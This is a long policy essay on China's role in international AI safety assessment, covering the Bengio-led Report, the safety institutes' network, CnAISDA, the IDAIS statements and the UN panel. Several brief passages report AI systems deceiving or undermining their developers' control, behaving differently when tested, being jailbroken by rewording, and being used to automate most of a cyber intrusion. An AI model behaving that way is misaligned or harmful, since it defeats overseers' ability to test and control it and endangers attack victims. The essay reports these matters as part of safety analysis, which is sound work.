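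Zeng talked about red lines for AI and the problem of systems that change themselves. According to Concordia AI's summary, his talk was mostly about his own ideas, including a "harmonious symbiosis" between people and AI. Ng chaired a discussion on international cooperation. Members of the Report's panel are supposed to promote its findings at home, but in Shanghai Bengio did most of the promoting, at an event run by the employer of one of the Report's writers.

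It is uncertain how much of this reached the government. China's premier, Li Qiang, spoke at the opening of the wider conference. Zhuang Mudi, the Shanghai official who opened the forum, publicly mentioned the Bletchley Declaration alongside China's own governance initiative. He evidently saw no conflict between the two, though he may not have read the interim report.

One speaker, Zhang Linghan, questioned an assumption behind the Report by pointing to the limits of governing AI according to its risks. Zhang is a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law and, like Zeng, a member of the UN's advisory body on AI. She said China was following an approach based on values, which separates immediate risks from uncertain future ones and also plans for development and infrastructure. The Report arranges its findings by type of risk, so a Chinese official could believe all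 of them and still find that the Report does not address the decisions he has to make. Research on environmental assessments suggests that this is a common reason governments ignore sound science.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, proposed a more modest aim for such meetings, which he called "safety in parallel". Experts from China and the United States would first compare good practice, and any agreement between their leaders could follow. A shared assessment suits this plan because it can give both sides the same evidence to work from at home, even while their leaders are not ready to agree.

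### The first report

The first report appeared in January 2025 with the same four people from mainland China in the same roles, although the writing team had grown from 16 to 29. Britain and Kenya had changed their panel members since the interim report, while China kept Zeng.

The new Chinese participant was a company, Zhipu, which develops language models and also trades as Zhipu.ai. Bengio had kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, then asked them to submit evidence for the full one. Bengio and colleagues list Zhipu among the full report's fourteen industry reviewers. At the Seoul summit, Zhipu had joined OpenAI, Google and other developers in promising to adopt a safety framework, so it was already the Chinese company most involved in these meetings. Its comments on the draft are unknown, as are Zeng's. Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and OpenAI are not on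 the list of reviewers. Bengio and colleagues also thank Concordia AI, which employed one of the writers, for its support and comments.

The risk chapters cover harms such as cyberattacks, loss of control and market concentration. None is about China or competition between states. This was probably wise, because nominees from both Beijing and Washington would comment on the text, but it left readers to work out how rivalry between the two might affect each risk.

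The writers finished the report on 5 December 2024. OpenAI then released early test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio added a note about them at the front. He wrote that o3 did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science, and that it made a breakthrough on one reasoning test he had thought out of reach until recently. He warned readers that AI had become more capable since his colleagues wrote the report's risk assessments.

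Bengio's note mentions DeepSeek, a Chinese company, in one sentence about cost. Part of o3's improvement came from inference scaling, which means giving a model more computing power while it works on a problem. This makes the model more expensive to use. Bengio cited DeepSeek's R1, released that month, as evidence that researchers were bringing the cost down. He did not mention that DeepSeek had published R1's weights for anyone to download, or consider what such a model from a Chinese company meant for the race between the two countries. The first report has a section on the risks of open-weight models, but its writers had finished work more than a month before R1 came out.

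## A network of safety institutes without China, 2024 to 2025

Two weeks before the writers finished the first report, nine countries and the European Union met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which did not include China.

Safety institutes test advanced AI models for governments and try to improve the tests. Britain and the United States announced the first two at Bletchley. Unlike the Report's writers, an institute's staff can produce new evidence, sometimes about models not yet released to the public. A place in the institutes' network therefore seemed to offer China a link to this testing that its seat on the advisory panel did not.

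### Members by invitation

The network grew out of the Seoul summit of May 2024, where ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. China Daily, a state newspaper, called China's absence from the signatories notable. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the American think tank CSIS, Germany and Italy signed at Seoul but did not become members in their own right, and Kenya became the tenth and last founding member. The other founders were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU.

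In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) said its members plan to share research, build common good practice for testing models, interpret test results in similar ways, and pass information and tools to countries in all regions. The statement doesn't require members to run joint tests or share results. The work on testing "may include" joint tests, and members will share the results of their own tests "as appropriate".

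In the week of the launch, the American and British institutes released early findings from their tests of a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had let them examine before release. TIME reported that both institutes found users could routinely get round the model's safeguards. The two institutes had arranged the tests between themselves and with the company, rather than through the network. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) advised against extending such access to the whole network in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a commentary written for the San Francisco meeting. They thought the companies' information was too sensitive, and the network had no means of making companies comply. Membership therefore gave Kenya no right to test an unreleased American model, and it would not have given China that right either.

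The network has no published rule for how a country joins. Adan and colleagues observed that it had no formal procedure for deciding eligibility or anything else, and was closer to a gathering than an organisation. Kenya had not signed the Seoul statement, and neither Kenya nor Australia had a safety institute when the United States invited them. In practice, countries seem to have joined if the hosts wanted them and no other member objected.

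This makes it hard to believe that China stayed out only because it had no institute. In *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, published the week of the launch, Elmgren and Guest wrote that China had received no invitation and examined why Beijing had been slow to prepare for one. Rival bodies in Beijing and Shanghai each hoped to become the national institute. A government that wants to lead on AI governance may not have liked copying a British and American invention. It would also have been embarrassing to set up an institute to join the network and then have Washington refuse.

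American politicians were also cautious. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, told the San Francisco meeting in a recorded speech that the Chinese Communist Party must not "write the rules of the road". Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, was less categorical. According to ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*, she said in September that every country ought to agree on preventing the use of AI in bioterrorism, and that officials were still working out which scientists might come. Some Chinese experts joined some of the meetings, according to *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an article from Stanford University's DigiChina project. Observers were still speculating in private about whether the organisers had kept China out or China had been too slow.

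Adan and colleagues wanted China to have a limited role in the network because it has companies near the frontier of AI development, and an accident or cyberattack involving one of their models would affect other countries too. They suggested that China could become an associate member without a vote, or that the network could admit particular Chinese laboratories and scientists as observers. They also suggested inviting them to a single project with an end date, so that a failed collaboration would do little damage.

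The usual objection to including China, that sharing knowledge with a rival is dangerous, holds for only some of the institutes' work. A better way to draw out a model's hidden abilities could also help a competing developer, and tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks may touch on state secrets. But much of the network's work has involved questions such as how to choose a benchmark or keep a log of test results, and security is a poor reason to exclude a rival from those discussions.

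The network's first guide to good practice, finished in July 2026, covers those subjects and how to make different teams' results comparable. Anyone can download it through a link in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute. Chinese evaluators can therefore use the guide, but they had no say in writing it, whereas their government's nominee can comment on every draft of the Report.

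After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network's members began calling it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name, which drops the word "safety", to evolving priorities. AISI still listed the original ten members in July 2026, and no report of China joining had appeared by early December.

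### China's counterpart

In July 2024, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, the Report's two senior advisers from Tsinghua University, publicly argued that China should set up a safety institute and take part in the new network. China responded seven months later with the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), introduced at an event alongside the Paris summit. Its founders presented it as the Chinese equivalent of a safety institute.

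It is a coalition of eight existing institutions. Six of them are Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. The other two, a think tank that tests AI models and a centre for industrial development, come under the industry ministry.

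This structure let the government avoid choosing one institution over the others, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews. It also matched how China already divided the work. Before the launch, *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, had identified the five Chinese bodies most like parts of the American and British institutes. CnAISDA included four of them, if Tsinghua's governance institute is counted as part of Tsinghua, and left out the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards.

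But CnAISDA is much less substantial than the British institute. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found no separate staff, research teams or budget, while the British institute had more than 100 full-time staff and about £50 million a year. They concluded that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad. Several of its members test models, but the association itself does not. Its website was only in English. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name and after it in its Chinese name, which may reflect what each audience wants to hear.

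CnAISDA's relationship to the government is unclear. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who announced CnAISDA in Paris, wrote that it had government support. Singer and colleagues found this credible but could not establish which ministry gave the support.

The overlap with the Report is mostly in the people involved. Yao was listed as a speaker at the launch. Singer and colleagues name him among the figures who built CnAISDA, together with Yi Zeng, China's nominee on the advisory panel, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises China's cabinet. CnAISDA gave a Tsinghua address and telephone number as its own. Zeng's case also shows the competition that came before CnAISDA. He had announced his own Chinese safety network in June 2024, and he runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. That institute is not one of the eight members, but the academy institute where he is a professor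 is one.

Yao now has two roles that are hard to separate. He advises Bengio as an individual, and he is also a leading figure in an association that describes itself as "representing China" in dealings with foreign institutes. This needn't affect his advice on a draft, but a foreign official who meets him can't be sure whether he is speaking for himself. The uncertainty may be useful to both of them, since they can try out ideas without committing anyone to them.

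In a newspaper article about the launch, Fu Ying disputed Bengio's warnings about releasing powerful models openly. She accepted that open models might be easier to misuse, but argued that openness helps people find their faults. Her argument suited China's national interest, since Chinese companies develop many of the leading open models, but many researchers in other countries make the same argument.

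At the launch, CnAISDA's founders circulated a document with six proposals. They wanted the UN to be the central forum for AI governance, with the safety institutes sharing good practice alongside it. They also asked scientists and governments to agree on the risks and on red lines, and to set early-warning thresholds for systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". Much of this could have come from a British or American institute in 2023. By 2025, when China took up this early concern with catastrophic risks, the newer institutes in France and India were paying little attention to them.

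CnAISDA has not brought China into the network, but some members deal directly with Chinese institutions. The British institute visited Zeng's institute in October 2024, and Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Such contact has become harder for Americans because the US government has put the Beijing academy on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations on it.

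The World AI Conference in Shanghai has become CnAISDA's main occasion for meeting foreigners. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the 2025 conference as an early opportunity for such meetings. On 18 July 2026, CnAISDA held a closed meeting there on testing and standards for advanced AI, with more than 70 participants. The Institute for AI International Governance, one of the hosts, reports in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) that they included members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Korea, countries that all belong to the institutes' network. Yao opened the meeting by arguing that nobody could make AI safe alone, and that open methods and repeatable tests would build trust. The network held its own meeting on testing in Seoul that month.

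China has also been building its own diplomatic alliance, the World AI Cooperation Organisation. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* that it had grown from 29 members to 38 by August 2026. The alliance is based on a doctrine of "digital sovereignty" and is no substitute for a network of people who test models.

### Statements from Venice and Shanghai

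The scientists, meanwhile, kept meeting without their governments at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which began at Ditchley Park in 2023 and continued in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that takes no money from corporate AI labs, supports the series.

In Venice in September 2024, the participants signed a statement calling AI safety a "global public good", meaning that all countries benefit from it, whoever pays. They asked governments for agreements and institutions that could coordinate the response to an AI emergency. They also called for fuller guarantees from developers that their most advanced systems were safe, and for funding for verification research, so that a state or company could check a rival's safety claims without having to trust it.

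Bengio, Zeng, Yao, Zhang and Xue all signed, two months before the network's launch in San Francisco. So did Kwok-Yan Lam, the head of Singapore's safety institute, which was part of the network. The Chinese scientists among them would have been the obvious people to represent China at the launch.

The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 was about AI systems that deceive their developers. Two members of CnAISDA, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, co-hosted it. The participants declared that some systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their developers' efforts to control them. They wanted governments to require thorough safety tests before and after release. They also proposed red lines that AI must never cross, with an international body to coordinate efforts to check compliance, and more work on systems that are safe by design.

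Afterwards they presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives. IDAIS doesn't name the officials or report what they replied. After the Beijing meeting of March 2024, the organisers wrote that officials had "expressed enthusiasm" for that statement. This didn't commit the officials to anything, but the scientists had at least been able to meet them.

Many of the same people were involved in these statements and the Report, but the two kinds of text work quite differently. Dialogue organisers invite people who are mostly worried already. The participants draft a page or two over a few days, and anyone who disagrees can decline to sign. Signatories endorse the whole text and can use it to tell governments what to do. The Report's contributors don't have to endorse its findings and can't use it to make demands.

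On deceptive AI, for example, the Shanghai signatories could simply state that the danger had begun to appear and move on to their demands. Under the Report's rules, the writers would have to explain in which experiments a model had deceived someone, how artificial the set-up was, and whether other researchers doubted that deception would happen in ordinary use. A minister needs those details to decide whether to believe in the problem.

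However, a signature is better evidence of what a particular Chinese scientist thinks than a seat on the panel. Zeng's signature in Venice shows that he agreed with the statement, but we can't infer from his seat on the panel that he agrees with the Report.

### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025 Singapore's government brought together about a hundred researchers from several countries, including China and the United States, to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Bengio, Zhang and Xue sat on the planning committee. The resulting paper, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), builds on the Report and sorts open research problems into three groups: assessing a system's risks, building systems that people can trust, and monitoring and controlling systems in use.

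Rivals can agree on a list like this more easily than on a finding. People who think loss of control is likely and people who dismiss it as fantasy may both want better ways to measure what a model can do. The participants also identified work that competitors have a reason to share, because an accident at one company would hurt them all. But nobody has to do the research or share the results.

Singapore was well placed to host because it is a founding member of the institutes' network and also works with Chinese laboratories. Smaller contacts have continued without any government leading them. In October 2026, a delegation from Concordia AI visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to brief its technical staff, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026). At the time, the Trump administration was considering new disclosure rules for American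 companies that use Chinese models.

### Three arrangements compared

The institutes' network is the only one of the three arrangements in the table that exists for governments to compare tests they have run themselves, and the only one without China.

| | Institutes' network | The Report | Unofficial dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | No published rules; the American hosts sent the first invitations | Governments and international organisations nominate the advisory panel; Bengio chooses the senior advisers and writers | The organisers of each meeting |
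| Whether China takes part | No, although some Chinese experts attended meetings in San Francisco in 2024 | Yes: a government nominee, two senior advisers from Tsinghua and a writer from Concordia AI | Yes: scientists and former officials attend as individuals, and Chinese institutions have helped to host |
| What information they exchange | Methods of testing, and test results when a member agrees to share them | Published research, evidence that companies submit, and comments on drafts | Research findings and personal opinions, mostly in private |
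| What comes out | Guidance for people who test AI models | A long review of the evidence, with no recommendations | Short signed statements that make demands of governments and developers; from Singapore, a list of research priorities |

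## The second report, with China and without the United States, 2025 to February 2026

The United States hosted the launch of the institutes' network, which did not include China. But when the second report appeared in February 2026, China had a nominee on the report's advisory panel and the United States did not.

China and the United States both had nominees in July 2025, according to the UK government's membership list. The American, Abby Warren, had replaced a colleague from the Department of Commerce after the first report came out. The second report lists 29 countries instead of 30, and the missing one is the United States. It does not name the countries' nominees, so the July list remains the best evidence that Yi Zeng still held China's seat.

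### Two updates in autumn 2025

The first key update, in October 2025, was about what AI models could do. In an article for the online publication Transformer, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained why the update could not wait for the next full edition. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, had been new in January, but by autumn developers were training every major model to reason this way.

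The best AI systems went from answering about 5 per cent of questions correctly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, at the start of 2025 to about 25 per cent. In January the best systems succeeded half the time at software tasks that would take a person about 40 minutes, and by August they did so at tasks that would take more than two hours. Some models could also detect when someone was testing them and behaved differently, which makes safety tests harder to interpret.

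All the company precautions in the article come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and no Chinese company appears. Each of the three had released a model with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help somebody make a biological or chemical weapon.

Bengio and colleagues also wrote that the update had the "backing of 30 countries". This suggests the United States was still taking part in October, unless they had carried the number over from the first report.

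The November update covered safeguards and risk management, as did the second report's third chapter. In that chapter's summary, Bengio and colleagues reported that developers had made it harder to trick a model into a harmful answer, but that users could still sometimes get one by rewording the request or splitting it into smaller steps.

### What Washington did

Bengio told TIME in February 2026 that the United States had commented on earlier versions of the second report but declined to sign the final one. The Department of Commerce did not respond to TIME, and the United States has not publicly explained its decision.

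When the United States did not "sign" the report, it probably withheld its name from the list of panel countries, since the rules of February 2024 don't ask any government to sign or approve the text. By then it had already used the main right of a panel seat, which is to comment on drafts. American officials may therefore have influenced passages of a report that their government does not back, and nobody outside the process can tell which ones.

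TIME left open whether the administration disliked the content or was retreating from international agreements in general. The retreat is well documented. In February 2025 the United States refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, and Vice President JD Vance claimed that regulation could "kill a transformative industry", as Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It* reported. In January 2026 the United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. In June, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told a summit in Washington that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). In September, Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) contrasted President Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi Jinping's position.

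This attitude doesn't explain the timing, however. Warren replaced her predecessor between January and July 2025, so the Trump administration most likely chose her. It was still willing then to have somebody on the panel, although it had already turned down the Paris declaration. Britain also turned down that declaration but kept running the Report's secretariat, so a government can evidently dislike international declarations about AI and still support a review of research.

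The withdrawals of January 2026, which included the order to leave the IPCC, best fit the timing of the change between July and February, but Bengio did not give them as the reason.

The US administration may also have objected to the content. The second report argues, in a passage on market failures, that companies may lack sufficient incentives to reduce harms to other people, and an administration opposed to regulation might not want its name on that. But the second report had also dropped the first report's sections on bias and environmental damage, which this administration would probably have found harder to accept, so the content had arguably moved closer to its views.

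TIME called the refusal largely symbolic because the Report does not depend on American support. American companies, including Anthropic and Meta, continued to review drafts. But the Report lost a member inside the US government whose task was to promote it there. Its supporters in Beijing could also no longer argue for it by pointing out that Washington backed the same text.

### Counting the Chinese participants

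The table below tracks Chinese participation across the contributor lists of the interim, first and second reports. It counts people by their listed institution, regardless of nationality, and shows Hong Kong separately. "Writers" includes lead writers but excludes the interim report's scientific coordinator and the first report's scientific lead.

| | Interim report, May 2024 | First report, January 2025 | Second report, February 2026 |
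|---|---|---|---|
| National nominees: mainland China | 1 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 1 of 29 |
| Senior advisers: mainland China | 2 of 26 | 2 of 32 | 2 of 24 |
| Senior advisers: Hong Kong | 1 of 26 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 24 |
| Writers: mainland China | 1 of 16 | 1 of 29 | 1 of 33 |
| Writers: Hong Kong | 1 of 16 | 1 of 29 | 0 of 33 |
| Industry reviewers: mainland China | None listed from any country | 1 of 14 | 0 of 18 |

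Institutions in mainland China have had the same four places every time, but the writing team has doubled, so the mainland's share of it has fallen from about 6 per cent to 3. If Hong Kong is included, the share has fallen from one writer in eight to one in 33. About half of the first report's writers worked at American institutions.

One of the Hong Kong changes is only a change of label, because the first report listed Pascale Fung under Meta alone.

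China's share of the drafting is very small for a country that develops so many of the models. The second report gives twelve examples of language systems, of which five are Chinese (DeepSeek-V3.2, Alibaba's Qwen3, Moonshot's Kimi K2, Tencent's Hunyuan-Large and Zhipu's GLM-4.5) and three are American. This is a rough measure, since the writers may have chosen the examples for variety, and none of their five examples of video generators is Chinese. Still, they could hardly have described the field without Chinese models, yet only one of them came from a Chinese organisation.

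A low count doesn't prove low influence. The writers are supposed to judge comments by their evidence, so one adviser's good comment could change a page, while another adviser might send nothing all year. The panel's comments, including Zeng's, remain unpublished. The table also leaves out people who trained in China and now work elsewhere, and the Chinese research that the writers cite, which may well matter more than the people on the list.

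The count of nominees says even less about influence, because each country gets one. China has the same weight on the panel as Rwanda.

### No Chinese company among the reviewers

Zhipu reviewed the first report, but no Chinese company is among the second report's industry reviewers. Neither the secretariat nor Zhipu has publicly explained this, so any explanation is a guess. The change involves only one company, and something as minor as an unanswered email could account for it.

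The secretariat may not have asked any Chinese company for comments, or it may have asked several and received none, since a company that comments takes on some risk and gets only a line in the acknowledgements. The risk may have looked greater by late 2025, because the British institute that houses most of the secretariat had replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security". A Chinese company's lawyers might reasonably hesitate to send information about a model to a foreign government's security institute.

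The companies may also have left the job to others. China had a nominee who could pass on their concerns, and CnAISDA to deal with foreign institutions. Or a company may have commented but preferred not to be listed. The secretariat could rule out some of these explanations by publishing the names of the companies it invited.

The second report included American companies and a Chinese government nominee, but no Chinese companies or American government nominee. The absence of Chinese companies probably hurt the quality of the evidence more than the absence of an American nominee. Bengio and colleagues complain that developers withhold much of what they know about their training data, safety problems and internal tests, and a nominee from the Chinese Academy of Sciences can't supply that information for DeepSeek or Alibaba.

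### How the text treats Chinese models

The longest account of a Chinese company's methods in the chapter on AI capabilities is about distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. As an example, Bengio and colleagues say that DeepSeek used worked reasoning from its R1 model to fine-tune "smaller student models, including DeepSeek-V3", at a reported cost of about $10,000 for V3. They add that the costs of V3's pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, "were not reported".

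Two details in this passage are wrong. V3 is the same size as R1, and DeepSeek's technical report on V3 put the cost of pre-training at about $5.3 million. Neither mistake affects the general point that distillation spreads advanced abilities cheaply. But anyone at DeepSeek would have noticed them at once, and company reviewers exist to catch such errors.

The writers also say that distillation can spread abilities even from closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights. They don't discuss which companies might have copied whose models.

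Chinese companies are less visible in the report's discussion of precautions. A box on how "major AI developers" assess biological and chemical risks describes only the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A graph of how well AI does on tests related to biological and chemical weapons also relies on figures from those companies. In the summary, Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework, a plan for managing risks as their models improve, in 2025. They describe most such efforts as voluntary.

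This emphasis may reflect which developers publish their test results. If OpenAI releases a long account of its biological tests and a Chinese developer releases none, a review of published evidence will describe OpenAI's. But a reader can't tell from the box whether Chinese developers test less or just publish less about their testing, and the two possibilities call for different responses from a government.

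The forecasts up to 2030 have a similar bias. As evidence on whether computing power can keep growing, the report cites spending plans by Meta and OpenAI and the electricity supply in the United States, where it says developers build most frontier models. It gives no figures for Chinese companies or China's power grid, so the forecasts are little help to a Chinese official trying to judge how far Chinese AI might advance by 2030.

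The report's discussion of open-weight models does not mention China, but its warnings apply mainly to the Chinese systems among its examples. All five Chinese language systems it lists have open weights, and none of the three American ones do. The report warns that nobody can recall an open-weight model and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. It also says that open models have large benefits for research and for people with few resources.

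### Countries without names

The section on cyberattacks describes attackers linked to states without naming the states. In one case from November 2025, "one AI developer" reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical points.

Bengio was more specific with a journalist, giving as an example the use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in cyberattacks in late 2025, allegedly by a Chinese state-sponsored group (Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio*). This is almost certainly the same case.

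The evidence that the writers left China out to please its nominee is weak. The Report also left out the company's name and didn't name any other state behind an attack. Leaving China out made scientific sense too, because the case matters to the Report for showing how much of an attack AI could carry out, which doesn't depend on where the attacker lived. Attribution also rests on intelligence that outside researchers usually can't check.

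The omission still makes the Report less useful. A minister responsible for cyber defence needs to know who is attacking, and will have to ask an intelligence agency, which rival governments won't trust. The Report can help Beijing and Washington agree on what AI-assisted hacking looks like, but it can't help them resolve an accusation that one of them is doing it.

The second report treats the chip dispute the same way. It mentions in half a sentence that export controls on advanced semiconductors could slow the development and use of AI, but does not name the countries involved. American restrictions on chip exports to China were more than three years old when the report was published.

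The report addresses rivalry most clearly in a passage on competition, which says that governments increasingly see AI as economically and strategically important. A country may then have to choose between advancing its own AI and adopting safety measures that would slow it down, particularly if it believes other countries are not adopting comparable ones. This describes the position of China and the United States quite exactly. It also shows that each would need to know what the other actually requires of its developers. The summary, probably the only part most ministers read, mentions only "a small number of regulatory regimes" that are turning company practices into law, without naming them.

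### Emerging risks only

The first report had sections on thirteen kinds of risk, and the second has sections on eight. The writers dropped the sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the gap between countries in AI research. They added one on human autonomy, which covers people's attachment to AI companions and the weakening of their critical thinking.

Bengio and colleagues say they focused on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities because what they call the "evidence dilemma" is worst for these risks. A government that acts early may adopt a useless or harmful policy, but one that waits for proof may leave people unprotected. Bengio and colleagues present the narrower report as a complement to work on AI's broader effects on society.

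The narrower scope probably makes it easier for Chinese and Western scientists to agree. A section on privacy could lead to an argument about state surveillance, and one on bias could lead to an argument about whose values a model should follow. Loss of control and biological weapons threaten everybody, and the three best-known Chinese participants had already signed statements with Bengio about the dangers of advanced AI.

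The report's treatment of loss of control also helps. Experts disagree sharply about this risk. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the problem in time. The report divides the question into three parts. An AI system would need abilities that let it undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. A sceptic in Shanghai and a worried researcher in Montreal can both accept this division and use it to find where they disagree. On the first part, the report found that systems in late 2025 lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant areas.

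But the writers acknowledge that emerging risks also have the thinnest evidence. Some are supported only by laboratory experiments, models and theory. Much of the evidence on biological weapons is secret or legally difficult to collect. Researchers usually test whether AI helps people carry out a harmless procedure that resembles a dangerous one, and some developers withhold the results. Chinese scientists can't easily check such a finding, though they could repeat a study of bias or energy use.

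The omissions also matter to governments that care more about catching up in AI than about catastrophic risks. The second report has no section on the research gap between rich and poor countries, which is part of the complaint China's delegation raised at Bletchley. It does warn that risks may take different forms in different countries, and it reports that models do worse in languages with little text online. In one study it cites, models answered 79 per cent of questions about everyday American culture correctly and 12 per cent of those about Ethiopian culture.

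The second report uses four scenarios that the OECD supplied for the years up to 2030. In these, progress in AI stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates until AI matches or exceeds people at most mental work. The OECD considered all four plausible. Governments with opposite expectations can accept such a wide range, but it is hard to plan from. China is not a member of the OECD, so its nominee may have seen the scenarios only once they were in the draft.

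## The UN panel and a second route for Chinese scientists, 2026

Nine days after the second report came out, the UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts, two of them Chinese, to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel), which will write its own assessment. Like the Report, the panel reviews existing research for governments and does not tell them what to do. China supported the panel, and the United States voted against it.

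### How the General Assembly chose 40 people

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution adopted on 26 August, established the panel. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and write one summary report a year, plus shorter thematic briefs when they see a need. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, so China and the United States can have at most two each. The panel's remit excludes military AI. The resolution also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments hear the panel's findings.

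Governments adopted the resolution without a vote, though the United States could have demanded one. That same morning, it demanded a vote on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* records that an earlier draft of the resolution left the choice of members to an independent committee. Under the final version, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, ran an open call and sent the Assembly a list of 40 names. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied in about five weeks, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. The UN selected the 40 for expertise and for a balance of disciplines, regions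 and gender, with "due consideration" for candidates whom governments had nominated. A government could therefore back a candidate, but unlike on the Report's advisory panel, it had no seat of its own to fill.

Guterres announced his list on 4 February 2026. IISD, a think tank that follows UN negotiations, reported that it included two people each from China, the United States and Germany. On 12 February the United States asked for a recorded vote on the whole list, and the Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and American allies voted in favour, according to AP (2026). About 70 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

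The American delegate objected to the panel "as currently constituted", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. That wording did not rule out a different panel, but she also called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", an objection that changing the members would not resolve. The United States still took part in the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July, where a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, spoke, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

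China's delegate asked the panel to make a "core issue" of capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, data and computing power to use AI. The delegate also wanted the panel's methods and publications to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. In its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), the Group of 77 and China, the bloc of developing countries with which China aligns itself at the UN, welcomed the list. The UN's summary of the Chinese speech contains nothing about catastrophic risk or loss of control, the subjects on which the Report's Chinese advisers had been signing statements since 2023. The scientists and their government evidently want an assessment for somewhat different reasons.

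Ukraine abstained because of the Russian member, whom the Ukrainian delegate accused of managing a leading state-owned bank. In the UN's summary of the debate, nobody objected to either Chinese member.

### Song Haitao and Wang Jian

Wang Jian founded Alibaba's cloud computing arm, Alibaba Cloud, and designed its systems. He is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and has directed Zhejiang Lab since July 2023. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* describes Song Haitao as an expert who connects technical innovation with "high-level policy-making and industrial transformation", but does not name his employer.

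Neither Wang nor Song is among the Report's known Chinese participants, and they come from a different part of Chinese AI. Wang made his name building computing infrastructure, and Song's biography covers only policy and industry. Most of the Report's participants are known for theory, ethics or safety, and only Ya-Qin Zhang, the former president of Baidu, has a background like Wang's. If Wang and Song accepted a finding about loss of control, that would be better evidence of wider Chinese opinion than another signature from Zeng.

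Chinese scientists also have a stronger formal position on the panel. Its 40 members write its publications, so one in 20 of the writers is a Chinese scientist, compared with one in 33 on the second report. Members are "experts on mission", a UN status that requires them to promise not to seek or accept instructions from any government, though this is hard to check in China or anywhere else.

The two Americans are Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer of the University of Colorado Boulder, both computer scientists. The US government voted against the list they were on, so it would be misleading to call them its nominees. Going by the members' biographies, eight members hold posts at American universities, including those who count towards Iran, Latvia and Senegal, and three more work for Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. No member from another country has a post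 in China. The limit on nationality gives China formal equality with the United States, but American institutions employ more than a quarter of the panel.

At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Bengio as co-chair with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. He has less power on the panel than over the Report, because the resolution doesn't let the co-chairs choose members or settle a disputed sentence by themselves.

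### The July report

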